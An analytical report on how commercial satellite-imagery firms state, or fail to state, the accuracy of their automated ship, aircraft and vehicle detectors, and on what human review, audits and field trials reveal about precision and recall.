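In April, Planet (2026) announced that its Pelican-4 satellite had detected aircraft on board, in an image of an airport at Alice Springs in Australia, with "80% detection accuracy". The company did not define accuracy. If the airport had 20 aircraft, any of these results would fit:

- The software found 16 aircraft and raised no false alarms, for a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 1.
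- It found all 20 and raised five false alarms, for a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.80.
- It found ten and raised six false alarms. Its total of 16 is 80 per cent of the true number, but its recall is 0.50 and its precision 0.63.

The figure also describes a first attempt on a single image, and Planet stated that it was still working on precision and recall. The figure is evidence that the software ran in orbit, but it gives little indication of how well the software will work elsewhere.

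According to Maxar's *Earthcube leverages SecureWatch to train its AI models*, the algorithms of Earthcube, an image analysis company, exceeded "95% accuracy" in 2020. If accuracy means the share of pixels or image tiles that the software labels correctly, a detector that finds nothing will score 95 per cent when 95 per cent of them are empty.

BlackSky publishes no accuracy figure. It advertises "industry-leading precision" and "bias-free intelligence", and it also made the precision claim when it announced the first Gen-3 detections. Without a figure for BlackSky or its competitors, outsiders cannot check whether its precision leads the industry. The bias-free claim is hard to accept for any detector trained on human labels, because it tends to learn the labellers' omissions too.

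BlackSky's *Gen-3 specifications* specify a position error for images of less than 10 metres at least 90 per cent of the time. For object detection, they list the types of object (vehicles, aircraft and vessels) but give no accuracy figure.

At BlackSky's scale, even a low error rate can produce many false detections. According to BlackSky's *AI is in our DNA*, a single image can yield information on 50,000 to 70,000 objects. If the software returned 60,000 detections with a precision of 0.99, well above any figure Planet publishes for ships or aircraft, 600 of them would be false. At Planet's ship precision of 0.89, 6,600 would be false.

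Orbital Insight sold its car detector through UP42, an online marketplace for satellite images and software. UP42's *Car detection* has a section headed "Training data and accuracy", which describes the training data (180,000 images from 50 countries) but gives no accuracy figure. It does list several limits. The detector works best in North America and Europe, and has trouble with heavy shadow, closely parked vehicles and desert. Its trouble with closely parked vehicles is a serious weakness because UP42 recommends the product for parking management and retail analysis.

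These limits are hard to reconcile with the company's own documentation. Orbital Insight's *Object Detection* describes the car detector for the same type of Airbus image as suitable for use worldwide and over wide areas, and tells customers they don't need to select individual car parks. The company also used Airbus images to count cars on Beijing's 4th Ring Road, which is outside the regions where UP42 promises the best results. Both totals could therefore be far from the true counts, though errors alone probably don't explain such a large rise.

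The company's aircraft products follow the same pattern. The "Performance" section of UP42's *Aircraft detection* reports that the developers used 2,500 images of 350 air bases and that the software counted 54,000 aircraft, but not how many of them were real. Orbital Insight's *Multi-Class Aircraft Detections*, a listing on Amazon's data marketplace, offers detections from 2017 at 342 Russian, Chinese and Middle Eastern airfields for $285,000 a year, with no refunds. The software sorts aircraft into fighters, bombers, passenger aircraft and others. The listing gives no error rate for any of these categories, although Orbital Insight calls its algorithms "best in class" in its material for defence buyers.

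A large training set is a reason to expect a detector to handle varied scenes, but its size does not measure how well the detector handles them. Planet trained its aircraft detector on about 15,000 labels and reports that it misses 22 per cent of the larger aircraft in its test. Orbital Insight's software counted more than three times as many aircraft, but its customers cannot calculate how many it missed.

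### Why firms publish so little

Planet publishes no recall figure for new roads and buildings because no standard set of labels exists, and it argues that any set it made would depend on the change detector itself. This is a fair objection to the cheapest way of building a test set, which is to let the software propose changes and have people confirm them. People could instead compare old and new images of randomly chosen places without seeing the software's output. The main obstacle to this is cost, because construction is rare in most places and people would have to look at a great deal of unchanged ground to find enough examples.

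Another reason is that accuracy depends on the scene. In *How accurate is VDS?*, the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) describes the results of its vessel detection service as generally very good, and explains that accuracy varies with the ship's size, shape and material, the quality of the image and the state of the sea. One figure cannot cover all these conditions, but Capella's table suggests that publishing several figures is better than publishing none.

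Airbus told customers in 2022 that it had tested all its detectors against independent ground truth and found high precision and recall, but it asked anyone who wanted the figures to contact the company. It did warn that its fully automatic detector of infrastructure changes might produce a significant fraction of false alarms.

Giving figures privately makes commercial sense when a few customers provide most of the revenue. Four customers supplied 89 per cent of BlackSky's revenue in 2025. Such large customers can ask for test results or run their own tests, so a published figure would mainly inform competitors and people without a contract. Customers might also treat a published figure as a promise. BlackSky and Planet both warn investors that flawed algorithms or poor data could make their products' output inaccurate, and that they could then lose customers, suffer damage to their reputations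 or face legal claims. Figures by aircraft type might also show a foreign air force which of its aircraft the software tends to miss. These are plausible reasons for keeping error rates private, but the companies do not give them.

The industry's argument for stating the positional accuracy of its images also supports publishing more about the accuracy of its detections. Maxar's *Decisions and consequences* argues that customers need a stated accuracy because a building can look sharp in an image and still be mapped in the wrong place. Maxar guarantees that 90 per cent of measured points lie within 5 metres of their true position. Customers can check this, and NASA (2025) tested both the positional accuracy and the sharpness of BlackSky's images. Position is easier to guarantee than detection because it depends less on what is in the picture, but customers need a stated accuracy for detections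 too, since a box drawn on a clear image may not contain a ship.

For now, customers have to do much of the checking themselves. Planet strongly recommends a trial over the customer's own area before relying on its construction detections, and the same advice makes sense for ships. To measure a recall of about 0.84 to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, the trial needs to include about 200 real ships. With 50 ships the margin is about 10 points, and the customer can't reliably tell a detector that misses one ship in four from one that misses one in ten.

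Checking the delivered detections would measure only precision. To find ships the software missed, somebody must search the images without relying on it, and the result depends on that person's eyesight and the quality of the image. Planet's *What is the smallest size vessel that can be detected?* warns that people, too, can mistake small islands, waves and clouds for boats. On a quiet coast, 200 ships over 25 metres may take months to appear, and Planet may have updated the model by then.

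## Four kinds of human check and who carries them out

The industry uses "human review" to mean any of four jobs. The company usually does three of them: correcting the labels that the model learns from, measuring the model's performance once it is in use, and accepting or rejecting each detection before delivery. Customers do the fourth when they test a detector on their own waters. A company that does any one of these jobs can truthfully tell buyers that people check its work.

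Suppose a detector keeps reporting the same small rock as a ship. Someone checking training labels may find the rock labeled as a ship and remove the label, making the next version of the model less likely to repeat the mistake. An auditor who finds the rock counts it as a false alarm in the measured error rate but leaves it in the feed. An analyst who confirms detections before delivery rejects it, so customers never see it. Without that analyst, a customer can delete the rock from their own copy, but other customers still receive it.

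| Check | Who does it | When | Errors it can catch | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking training labels | Supervisors and second labellers | Before training | Unlabelled objects, badly drawn boxes, wrong classes | Corrected labels, which the company keeps |
| Audit | The company's quality staff, or the customer's | At intervals while the model is in use | The rate of false alarms, and of misses if people search whole images | An error rate with a margin |
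| Confirmation before delivery | The company's analysts | Between the software's run and delivery | Individual false alarms and wrong classes | A decision on each detection, which the company may not pass on |
| Customer review | The customer's analysts | After delivery | False alarms and wrong classes in the delivered file | An edited file, which the customer keeps |

### Checking the labels

BlackSky's job advertisements describe this work more fully than its marketing does. One, for a *Senior Image Annotation/Quality Control Analyst*, appeared on a job board on 4 January 2026, offering $100,000 to $115,000 a year and requiring at least five years' experience. Much of the job takes place before labelling begins. The analyst finds places where the objects of interest exist, picks the images, draws up the list of classes and writes the labellers' instructions. During labelling, the analyst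 oversees remote teams and tracks the quality of their work.

Choosing places where the objects exist is sensible for training, but if BlackSky also draws its test images from those places, its measured precision will be higher than its actual precision on quiet stretches of coast. The same may be true of Planet.

In the advertisement, BlackSky asks for experience with workforces such as CloudFactory, Hive or iMerit, which supply labellers to other companies, but doesn't say which of them it uses. BlackSky also tells customers, under the heading "Built by experts, not outsourced" in its description of its AI, that it creates its training data in-house. Both descriptions can be true if BlackSky's staff design and check the datasets while contractors draw the boxes, so "in-house" doesn't necessarily mean that an imagery analyst drew every label.

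BlackSky's *Staff Machine Learning Quality Engineer* is a more senior post with most of the same duties. BlackSky asks for eight years' experience, and the engineer is in charge of the whole labelling pipeline. Both posts support a programme that requires US-born citizens, which suggests that the people who check labels for BlackSky's products also work for the government.

In a notice on the job board Space Talent, Maxar advertised for more junior checkers to validate existing labels for quality and consistency and flag errors, and offered training in the mapping software. SpaceKnow, another company that sells detections from other operators' satellites, keeps the whole process in-house. Its brochure for defence buyers describes labelling images pixel by pixel, followed by "thorough testing" (SpaceKnow, 2024).

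Of these companies, BlackSky comes closest to revealing that it measures its labellers' work, since both advertisements ask for tools to track labelling performance. None of the companies publishes a pass mark like xView's, so outsiders can't tell how many label errors they tolerate.

### Auditing a model in use

A model trained on good labels may still perform poorly a year later if a new satellite produces slightly different images, or if a customer orders detections in a part of the world where the boats differ from those in the training data. When BlackSky released its first Gen-3 detections, its chief executive, Brian O'Toole, said the company's model transfers very well between older satellites, newer ones and other companies' images. An audit of the detections from each source would test that claim.

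The senior analyst in BlackSky's advertisement also does this work, using statistical methods to assess models "in development and production" and reporting on their quality. The analyst also measures models against service-level agreements, which are promises to customers about performance. BlackSky doesn't disclose what it promises. The wording suggests a standard for the model's output, such as a minimum precision, but these agreements often cover delivery times too.

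Planet has published the result of one audit, a precision of 0.94 for new roads and buildings, but gives the sample size only as "hundreds". The margin of error would be about 2.7 percentage points either way with 300 detections, and about 1.6 with 900. Planet does not say who did the audit or whether anyone has repeated it.

Sometimes the customer has to do the auditing. Preligens, a French defence software company now called Safran.AI, installs its detectors on customers' own systems, where it may not see the images or the results. Preligens says its staff test each detector quantitatively and qualitatively before release and make sure users will have the measurements they need to monitor it afterwards. The company releases new versions every six weeks, so an audit may describe a detector that the customer has already replaced.

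### What a sample can show

An auditor takes 400 detections at random from a month's output, looks at each one in its image and finds that 356 are correct, or 89 per cent. Another random 400 would give a slightly different result. The usual formula for the margin, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of detections that are correct and n is the sample size. The margin comes to 0.031, so the precision for the whole month is probably between 86 and 92 per cent. Halving the margin requires checking four times as many detections. The size of the month's output hardly affects the margin, which is almost the same for a sample of 400 from five million detections as for one from 50,000.

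The audit supports a promised precision of 0.85, but it can't show whether the company is meeting a promise of 0.90. The sample is also too small to detect a slow decline. If 92 per cent of the previous month's 400 detections were correct, the apparent fall is 3 points, but the margin of error on the difference between the two months is about 4 points.

The formula assumes that the detections are independent of one another. An auditor who saves time by taking 40 detections from each of ten images breaks that assumption, because one bank of cloud or patch of rough sea can cause many false alarms in the same image. Even if the correlation between detections in the same image is only 0.1, the 400 carry as much information as about 82 independent ones:

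Effective sample = 400 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.1) ≈ 82

The margin then grows to about 7 points. The auditor's mistakes are a separate source of error. An auditor who wrongly accepts a quarter of the 44 false alarms will report a precision of 92 per cent, and checking a larger sample in the same way will produce about the same error.

Checking the 400 detections measures only precision. To estimate recall, a person has to search whole images, chosen at random and shown without the software's boxes, which takes far longer. The image behind the sample record in Planet's vessel specification covers about 530 square kilometres, or about 59 million pixels at 3 metres each. On a screen that displays 2 million pixels at a time, it fills about 29 screens. At 20 seconds per screen, one person needs nearly ten minutes to search it.

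If there is one ship for every five images, finding the 200 ships needed to measure recall to within 5 points means searching 1,000 images, which takes about 160 hours. Checking 400 detections at 15 seconds each takes less than two hours. The times and the density of ships are invented for illustration.

The searcher can estimate the software's recall without finding every ship. Suppose a person finds 90 of the 100 ships in a set of images, and the software found 76 of those 90. The estimated recall is 0.84, which is right as long as the ten ships the person missed were no harder for the software to detect than the others. They probably were harder, so the estimate is likely somewhat high.

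The company, unlike its customers, can also run a cheaper check by reviewing a sample of the boxes that its threshold discards. This finds ships to which the model gave a low score, but not ships for which it drew no box.

### Confirmation before delivery

The best evidence that people check BlackSky's output is the company's job advertisement for an entry-level analyst. The job requires six months' experience and pays $57,000 to $67,000 a year. The duties include "conducting QA/QC on analytic outputs" (quality assurance and quality control) to support customer programmes. The analyst is part of the geospatial analysis team, separate from the machine learning staff who manage labels and measure models.

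The phrase could mean that the analyst accepts or rejects every detection for certain customers, looks over a sample, or proofreads the maps in a finished report. These checks would have very different effects on the errors a customer receives. The advertisement does show that BlackSky pays people to look at some of the software's results.

Planet describes no such step. According to Planet's *Analytics Overview*, its models process each new image automatically and add the results to the customer's subscription. The records for ships and aircraft have no field for a reviewer's decision, so the customer could not tell whether anyone at Planet had looked at a detection.

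Some maritime services have people check the software's output before it reaches the customer. EMSA runs automatic algorithms and says the work is "supervised by a human". In *Vessel Detection Services*, KSAT, a Norwegian company that operates satellite ground stations, says it combines statistical methods, neural networks and human experts. KSAT works around the clock and promises results within minutes of receiving the data. Airbus lets maritime customers choose between fully automated services and ones that add human expertise. None of the three says what share of detections a person examines, and a supervisor who watches for obvious failures checks much less than an analyst who decides on every ship.

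Words such as "verified" and "confirmed" are a poor guide to whether a person was involved:

- Ursa Space promises a "verified insights report" in minutes but does not identify who or what verifies it.
- SynMax, which tracks ships for navies and insurers, sells "verified events with full provenance". It describes verification as comparing the positions that ships broadcast with satellite images.
- Vantor's monitoring system, Sentry, moves "from detection to confirmation without manual intervention", according to the trade publication ExecutiveBiz. In this case confirmation seems to mean a follow-up image from another sensor.
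- A surveillance campaign off the Marshall Islands detected 43 vessels and confirmed six high-priority targets, as reported in SpaceNews' *As satellite imagery evolves, its role in operations comes into view* (2026). The targets were high-priority ones, so the other 37 were not necessarily false alarms.

Checking a detection against another image can provide better evidence than re-examining the original. If a radar satellite detects a metal object where an optical image showed a faint white streak, the streak was probably not a wave. But the second detector makes its own mistakes, and a rock will show up in both images, so a match does not rule one out.

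SkyTruth, a non-profit that monitors pollution from space, explains its checks far more openly. Its Cerulean platform finds likely oil slicks in radar images and publishes them on a map, along with ships or platforms that may be responsible. According to SkyTruth's *Verified Slicks* (2025), users can ask an expert to review any slick and receive an answer within two weeks, or sooner if their deadline is urgent. The expert studies the shape of the dark patch in the image, the wind and the nearby ship traffic.

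The result is public. A confirmed slick gets a blue tick, a false alarm disappears from the default map, and an ambiguous one stays with a flag. The expert judges the suspected source separately, and so can be certain of a slick but unsure which ship caused it. Commercial records that contain only a box and a score can't show this distinction.

Even SkyTruth's record could not be used to calculate Cerulean's precision, because users choose which slicks to submit and may favour doubtful ones or ones near a ship they already suspect. For a Greenpeace investigation in the Black Sea, SkyTruth's analysts narrowed the software's detections to 170 confirmed slicks, but SkyTruth doesn't report how many detections they started with.

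The commercial firms publish less. BlackSky, Planet, Vantor, Ursa, SpaceKnow, Safran.AI, SynMax, KSAT and Airbus do not appear to have published any of the following:

- the share of detections that a person examines before delivery, or the share that person rejects
- the number of reviewers, or the time they spend on each detection
- how often two reviewers disagree about the same object
- a regular series of audit results
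- the accuracy promised in their service-level agreements

### Review by the customer

Planet gives its customers a tool for checking detections of new roads and buildings. It is part of the web viewer in which they can also set their own threshold, and Planet documents it step by step:

1. The customer clicks "Review & Export". The viewer shows the location of the first detection in six frames, one for each week or month, depending on the subscription. The oldest is at the top left, and the one in which the software detected the change is at the bottom right.
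2. The customer clicks the frame in which the road or building first appears, and the viewer loads the next detection.
3. If nothing has been built, the customer clicks "No Change", and the viewer leaves that detection out of the reviewed export.
4. If the frames are too coarse to tell, customers with the right access can order a sharper SkySat image from the same screen, which also shows the confidence score and coordinates.
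5. The customer exports either the reviewed detections or all of them, whatever their review status.

Asking a reviewer when the change appeared is a better test than asking whether the software was right, because the reviewer has to compare the frames to answer. A reviewer who can't find when the change appeared has reason to doubt the detection.

Customers can leave the review at any time, and the reviewed file they export contains only validated detections. Someone who starts with 200 detections, examines 120 and rejects ten will export 110. The file omits the 80 unexamined detections as well as the ten false alarms, so a colleague who opens it could mistake it for the result of a finished review. The review also doesn't include new buildings that the software missed.

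Planet documents this workflow only for construction. For ships and aircraft, the same guide describes a map of detections, a heatmap and a confidence filter. The six frames would be of little use for ships, which, unlike roads, may be gone within hours. Planet links each detection to its source image so customers can check it, but buyers of the standard vessel product have to get the image elsewhere.

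Keeping a record of these decisions is also awkward. Planet calculates the identifier for each vessel detection from the image, the model version, the confidence score and the bounding box. If Planet later corrects the ship's position, the identifier changes, and a decision filed under the old one no longer matches the detection. Customers would have to keep the separate feature identifier as well, or match their decisions to detections by place and time.

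SpaceKnow also leaves the decision to its customers. Its software, Guardian, automates "the first pass" and flags activity for analysts, according to SpaceKnow's *Satellite monitoring for defense and intelligence*. Each detection appears on the source image with its coordinates and date, so an analyst can verify it before putting it in a report. In its 2024 brochure, the company told defence buyers that its interface required "only basic training".

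Learning to read an image is harder than learning to use an interface. SkyTruth's Brendan Jarrell says that recognising oil in radar images is a skill people learn over time, and that weather often confuses beginners. SkyTruth encourages users to inspect the images themselves, but the request it receives most often is for its own experts to do it.

The delivery format also affects which errors a reviewer can catch. Starboard, a New Zealand company whose software helps governments watch ships, explains that customers typically receive each automatic detection as an image chip, a small cutout showing the vessel and its immediate surroundings. It warns that the algorithms make mistakes, which analysts have to spot. A chip makes it easy to reject a wave that the software mistook for a ship, but a reviewer who sees only chips cannot notice a ship that the software missed. A tight cutout may also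 leave out the breakers that would show that a supposed ship is a rock.

### What "No Man in the Loop" meant

*The new and increasing contribution of High Resolution SmallSat Optical Constellations*, a BlackSky workshop abstract by Hanna and McGonigle, lists "'No Man in the Loop' imagery QA and Delivery" among the company's strengths. BlackSky had four satellites in orbit at the time and expected to launch four more in January 2020. Imagery QA means checking the picture, for example for blur or cloud. The abstract lists analytics separately, without the phrase "No Man in the Loop".

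So the abstract is evidence that BlackSky had stopped using people to approve pictures before sending them out. It doesn't cover whether anyone checked the ships or vehicles that the software found in those pictures, and therefore doesn't prove that BlackSky delivered unconfirmed detections in 2019.

BlackSky's newer claims are broader and include detections. It now tells customers that its system "runs entirely on its own" from receiving an order for imagery and analytics to delivering the data. If something goes wrong, software diagnoses the fault and tries to fix it before calling a person. These claims rule out an analyst approving each detection in the standard service. The entry-level post can still be consistent with them if the analyst works on special programmes for particular customers or checks detections after delivery.

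Airbus' *Earth observation* states that "there is always a human in the loop" and that AI helps people make informed decisions but does not decide on actions itself. The human here is the person who acts on the information. A coast guard officer who sends out a boat in response to an unchecked detection is in the loop in this sense, even though the supposed vessel may be a wave.

### The argument over delivery without confirmation

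BlackSky makes the fullest case for delivering detections that nobody has confirmed, starting with their volume. In an image of the motor racing circuit near Barcelona, its software detected 29,725 vehicles in 51 seconds. A person spending two seconds on each would need about 16 and a half hours, at a cost of roughly $500 based on the salary BlackSky offers entry-level analysts.

Fast delivery makes the problem worse. BlackSky typically delivers within 90 minutes of taking an image and wants to cut that to 60. To confirm the Barcelona vehicles within 90 minutes, 11 people would have to start as soon as the satellite took the picture and do nothing else. Vantor promises buyers that Sentry removes the "bottleneck" of manual collection and analysis. According to SpaceWar, the radar satellite operator ICEYE and its software partner SATIM market their automatic detections as reducing dependence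 on manual review. They report an accuracy above 90 per cent, but SpaceWar's account does not define accuracy.

These arguments are strong for cars and much weaker for ships and aircraft. One person could check an airfield with 60 aircraft in two minutes at the same pace of two seconds each, or in half an hour at 30 seconds each. KSAT also promises results within minutes from a service that uses human experts, which suggests that some checking is compatible with fast delivery.

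BlackSky's remaining argument is that automation is consistent. A model gives the same result each time it processes the same image, while the people who counted cars for Maxar in Ulsan differed by hundreds. Consistency helps customers who follow trends. If software finds about 84 per cent of the ships in a port every week, a 20 per cent rise in its count probably reflects a real rise in traffic, which a change of reviewer might hide. But a consistent model also repeats its mistakes, and it will count the rock as a ship every week until somebody corrects it. BlackSky also claims, without giving figures, that automation reduces false alarms by removing human bias. Removing reviewers would reduce false alarms only if they accepted the software's false alarms and added more of their own.

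Scot Currie, then BlackSky's chief solutions architect and previously a manager of imagery programmes at NGA, made one of the clearest statements of the opposing case. He argued that customers needed to trust the information and that this still took a lot of analysts' labour (Erwin, 2021, in SpaceNews). He expected machines to become the main users of imagery within 10 to 20 years and accepted that there would be some false alarms, adding, "But humans make errors too."

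Currie's view and BlackSky's present one can be reconciled. If BlackSky now delivers detections without a human check and its customers still want one, the customers must do the checking themselves. O'Toole promised in 2025 that analysts could find changes "without requiring extensive manual review", which leaves them with some review to do. Several customers watching the same port may then each reject the same mistakenly flagged rock, when one BlackSky analyst could have rejected it for all of them.

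SkyTruth argues that people should confirm its detections because journalists, campaigners and maritime police use them to accuse particular ships of dumping oil, and a false accusation would damage those users' credibility. It estimates that automation makes the search for slicks over 100 times more efficient and considers it essential, but insists that software cannot replace a trained analyst.

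Human confirmation is most useful where objects are rare, because more of the detections there are false, and it also takes the least time per image, because there are fewer detections to check. None of these companies makes this argument, but it follows from how precision is calculated. In the stretch of sea with ten ships and 104 false alarms, the software returns 112 detections, of which only eight are real. One person could check them all in under an hour at 30 seconds each. This only helps if the person can tell a ship from a wave at 3 metres per pixel.

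A company could also confirm only the most important detections. Currie proposed having the machine count and raise an alert, then using another satellite to verify it. SkyTruth checks a detection only when a user asks. Its two-week limit is fast enough for an investigation into months of dumping, but too slow for a patrol boat trying to catch the ship.

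## How confirmation by a person changes the error rate

A person who confirms detections can make two kinds of mistake: rejecting a real object and accepting a false alarm. Two rates are therefore enough to calculate what the reviewer does to precision and recall:

- a is the share of true detections that the reviewer accepts.
- b is the share of false alarms that the reviewer accepts.

If the software has precision P and recall R, then after review:

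Recall = a × R

Precision = (a × P) ÷ (a × P + b × (1 − P))

Planet's aircraft detector has a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.78. Out of 100 aircraft, it finds 78 and adds about 12 false alarms. If a reviewer accepts 95 per cent of the true detections and 20 per cent of the false alarms, 74 aircraft and 2 false alarms remain, so precision rises to 0.97 and recall falls to 0.74. Both acceptance rates are assumptions, since satellite companies don't publish the real ones.

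The delivered file has far fewer false detections, but the total number of errors falls only from 34 to 28 because most of the original errors were misses, and the reviewer adds four more. The table compares this reviewer with two others, whose rates are also invented.

| Reviewer | a | b | Aircraft passed on | False alarms passed on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 78 | 12 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
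| As above | 0.95 | 0.20 | 74 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Strict | 0.80 | 0.05 | 62 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Lenient | 0.99 | 0.80 | 77 | 9 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The strict reviewer delivers a file with almost no false alarms but rejects 16 real aircraft. Customers can see false alarms in a file but not the aircraft missing from it, so a company that judges its reviewers by customer complaints may push them towards strictness. If b stays at 0.20, a reviewer who rejects more than about 8 per cent of the real aircraft makes F1 lower than it would be without review.

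Where objects are rare, a reviewer has to be far better at rejecting false alarms. In the stretch of sea with ten ships and 104 false alarms, the reviewer who accepts 20 per cent of false alarms would confirm 8 ships and 21 false alarms, for a precision of 0.28. That is four times the precision of the raw output, but most of the confirmed detections would still be waves or cloud. To reach a precision of 0.9, the reviewer would have to accept fewer than one false alarm in a hundred.

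Reviewers' error rates have been measured for ordinary photographs. In *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016) had five people judge whether a box drawn by software fitted its intended object, with an overlap score of at least 0.5. They took 1.6 seconds per box, with error rates of 14.8 per cent for "yes" judgements and 8.5 per cent for "no" judgements. If this means that they accepted 14.8 per cent of the bad boxes and rejected 8.5 per cent of the good ones, the same rates would raise the precision of Planet's aircraft detections to 0.98, lower recall to 0.71 and leave F1 at 0.82. The wording could also mean that 14.8 per cent of the accepted boxes were bad, in which case the share of bad boxes they accepted depends on how many they saw.

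### Why misses survive

Confirmation can't raise recall, because a can't be more than 1. A reviewer who sees only the software's detections never judges the 22 aircraft the software missed. There are two ways to recover some of them.

The cheaper option is to lower the threshold and have the reviewer remove the extra false alarms. In the earlier example with 20 ships, the software returned 16 ships and 2 false alarms at a threshold of 0.5, and 18 ships and 4 false alarms at 0.3. If a reviewer checks the longer list and, as assumed above, accepts 95% of the real ships and 20% of the false alarms, precision is about 0.96 and recall about 0.86, compared with 0.89 and 0.80 for the unreviewed list at 0.5. The reviewer has only four more boxes to check here, but in real images the number of false alarms may grow much faster as the threshold falls.

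The other remedy is for an analyst to search the whole image without seeing the software's boxes. Suppose the analyst finds 80 per cent of all aircraft. If the analyst also finds 80 per cent of the aircraft the software missed, combining the two lists raises recall from 0.78 to 0.96. If those aircraft are harder for people to find too, and the analyst finds only 40 per cent of them, the combined recall is 0.87.

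### A field test in Wisconsin

The strongest evidence on confirmation comes from a trial of software that searches satellite images for spread manure, because people went to the fields to check. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025) describe the trial, which ran in February and March 2023, in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*. Large livestock farms in Wisconsin need a state permit and mostly may not spread manure in those months, when it easily washes off frozen ground into rivers.

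The images came from Planet, at 3 metres per pixel. The Stanford University team used YOLOv5, a general-purpose object detector, which it had retrained on images from three earlier winters. At least two people had drawn boxes around suspected manure in those training images, which contained 1,813 examples from 96 farm locations. During the trial, the model searched areas about 6 kilometres across around known large farms, usually in images from the day before.

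Two organisations checked the detections separately. The state regulator, the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources, received those that scored above 0.5 and lay on fields where large farms may spread manure at other times of year. Its central office reviewed each one and kept those that seemed more likely than not to be manure. Regional specialists then visited the sites or contacted the farmers.

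The Environmental Law and Policy Center, a campaign group, did not screen the detections before sending 15 volunteers to check them. It chose the highest-scoring detections within 25 kilometres of the volunteers, up to five each time the model ran. The volunteers drove about 4,300 miles and looked at the fields from public roads. Nine out of ten visits took place within a day of the group receiving the detection.

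| | State regulator | Campaign group |
|---|---|---|
| Detections received | 533 | 536 |
| Followed up | 123 | 383 |
| Field visible from the road | Not applicable | 284 |
| Manure confirmed | 64 | 93 |

The regulator confirmed manure at 12 per cent of all the detections it received and at 52 per cent of those that passed its staff's screening. Before screening, the confirmation rate was about 35 per cent for detections with confidence scores above 0.8 and under 10 per cent for those between 0.5 and 0.6. After screening, the regulator confirmed low-scoring detections as often as high-scoring ones. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would therefore have produced a lower confirmation rate than screening did, and would have discarded every real case with a lower score.

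The campaign group's rates by score were similar, but in those rates, fields that nobody visited or could see count as unconfirmed. Among the 284 fields that volunteers could see, 33 per cent had manure, so the software's precision was probably higher than those rates.

The gain from 12 to 52 per cent has the same weakness, because the researchers assumed that every detection the staff screened out was a false alarm. The volunteers found manure at eight of the 24 sites they visited that the regulator had received but not followed up, which casts doubt on this assumption. The table shows how much the assumption matters for the 410 detections without follow-up.

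| Share of the 410 that were real | Precision before screening | a | b | Precision after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the researchers' assumption) | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| One in ten | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| One in three | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.52 |

One in three is probably too high, because the volunteers were sent only to high-scoring detections and a farmer may have spread manure after the satellite passed. But even if only one in ten was real, the screeners rejected about four in ten real cases. The trial is good evidence that trained staff can remove most false alarms, but it does not establish how many real detections they also removed.

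It also provides rare evidence of what the software missed. While driving around, the volunteers came across 34 other fields with manure. Five reports were too vague to place on a map, and 14 fields lay outside the search area. Of the remaining 15, the model had detected two but scored them too low for follow-up, and it had missed 13. When the researchers looked through the satellite images for those 13, they could see manure in only one, often because the image was poor or missing. Lowering the threshold would have recovered the two low-scoring fields, and a second person searching the images might have found one more. The volunteers found these fields by chance, so they are not a representative sample, but they suggest that many misses are invisible to a reviewer who has only the images.

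Only 11 of the regulator's 64 confirmed detections were clear violations. Most of the others came from smaller farms, which the ban doesn't cover, or from before 1 February. Staff doubted that the system was worth the effort in its current form, although complaints from the public usually turn up only one or two violations a year.

### School mapping: a gain that nobody has measured

Other projects assume that review helps. *A Multi-tiered Human-in-the-loop Approach for Interactive School Mapping* (Fibaek, Riley and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that staff of the European Space Agency and UNICEF built to find unmapped schools in Africa. The first stage uses population, settlement type and similar data to predict where schools are likely to be, with an F1 of 0.90. A second model examines high-resolution images of those places and classifies squares as with or without a school, with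 83.2 per cent accuracy. People then check its candidates on a map.

The first two results were measured, but the third stage has no measurements yet. The researchers call it "critical to the framework's success" and expect it to improve precision significantly, based on gains that other projects reported and their own experience of cleaning the school records by hand. They concede that an expert may not be able to confirm every school and may only be able to rule out obvious mistakes.

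The team tested another stage, which used free satellite images at 10 metres per pixel, and dropped it because it added too little to justify the cost. Human review should also be tested for whether it adds enough to justify its cost. That test would need a sample of candidates whose true status is known from visits, which the researchers say is still to be done.

### Missile sites in China

An older experiment, described in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017), measured human confirmation on a task much closer to military work. The University of Missouri team trained a neural network on 94 missile sites elsewhere in China, then used it to search about 88,600 square kilometres of the country's south-east in images at 1 metre per pixel. The network scored 19.7 million overlapping image squares, and software kept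 those that scored at least 0.99 and merged neighbouring ones into 2,079 candidates.

Only 15 of the candidates were real missile sites, a precision of 0.007. Six people then reviewed the list. Four were novices who had never analysed satellite images, and two, including an author of the paper, had at least 1,000 hours' experience but no formal training. They saw each candidate in a box within a wider scene, next to a close-up, and pressed a key to accept or reject it. For comparison, three students with several hundred hours' experience searched the area without the software.

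| Group | Real sites found by each person, out of 16 | False sites reported by each person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three students, unaided | 15, 12, 14 | 0, 2, 0 | 42 to 77 hours |
| Four novices, checking candidates | 15, 15, 11, 14 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 35 to 50 minutes |
| Two experienced people, checking candidates | 15, 15 | 0, 0 | 27 and 59 minutes |

The novices spent about 1.2 seconds on each candidate. Together they accepted 92 per cent of the real sites they saw and about one false candidate in 2,750, so precision rose from 0.007 to about 0.95. This rate of accepting false candidates is far lower than the b of 0.20 assumed for aircraft. Review can be this accurate when the object is distinctive. These missile sites are up to 250 metres across, usually with four to six launch pads in a ring around a central position.

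The sixteenth site shows the limit of the method. The network detected it with a score of 99.999 per cent, but the merging software discarded any detection that had no neighbours. All six reviewers therefore missed the site, which all three unaided students had found. Even a test of the model's recall would not have revealed the loss, because it happened in a processing step between the model and the reviewer.

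The least successful novice also rejected four real sites on the list. One had its launch pads in a semicircle, unlike any other site in the team's Chinese data. A reviewer who has learned from typical examples may reject the unusual objects that an intelligence agency most wants to know about.

Nobody visited the sites, so the count of 16 also depends on human judgment. Fourteen came from a public list, and the team added two after the unaided students found them. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020), a follow-up over the same area, still used these 16 as its ground truth. A site that was missing from the list and overlooked by every searcher would not be counted as a miss.

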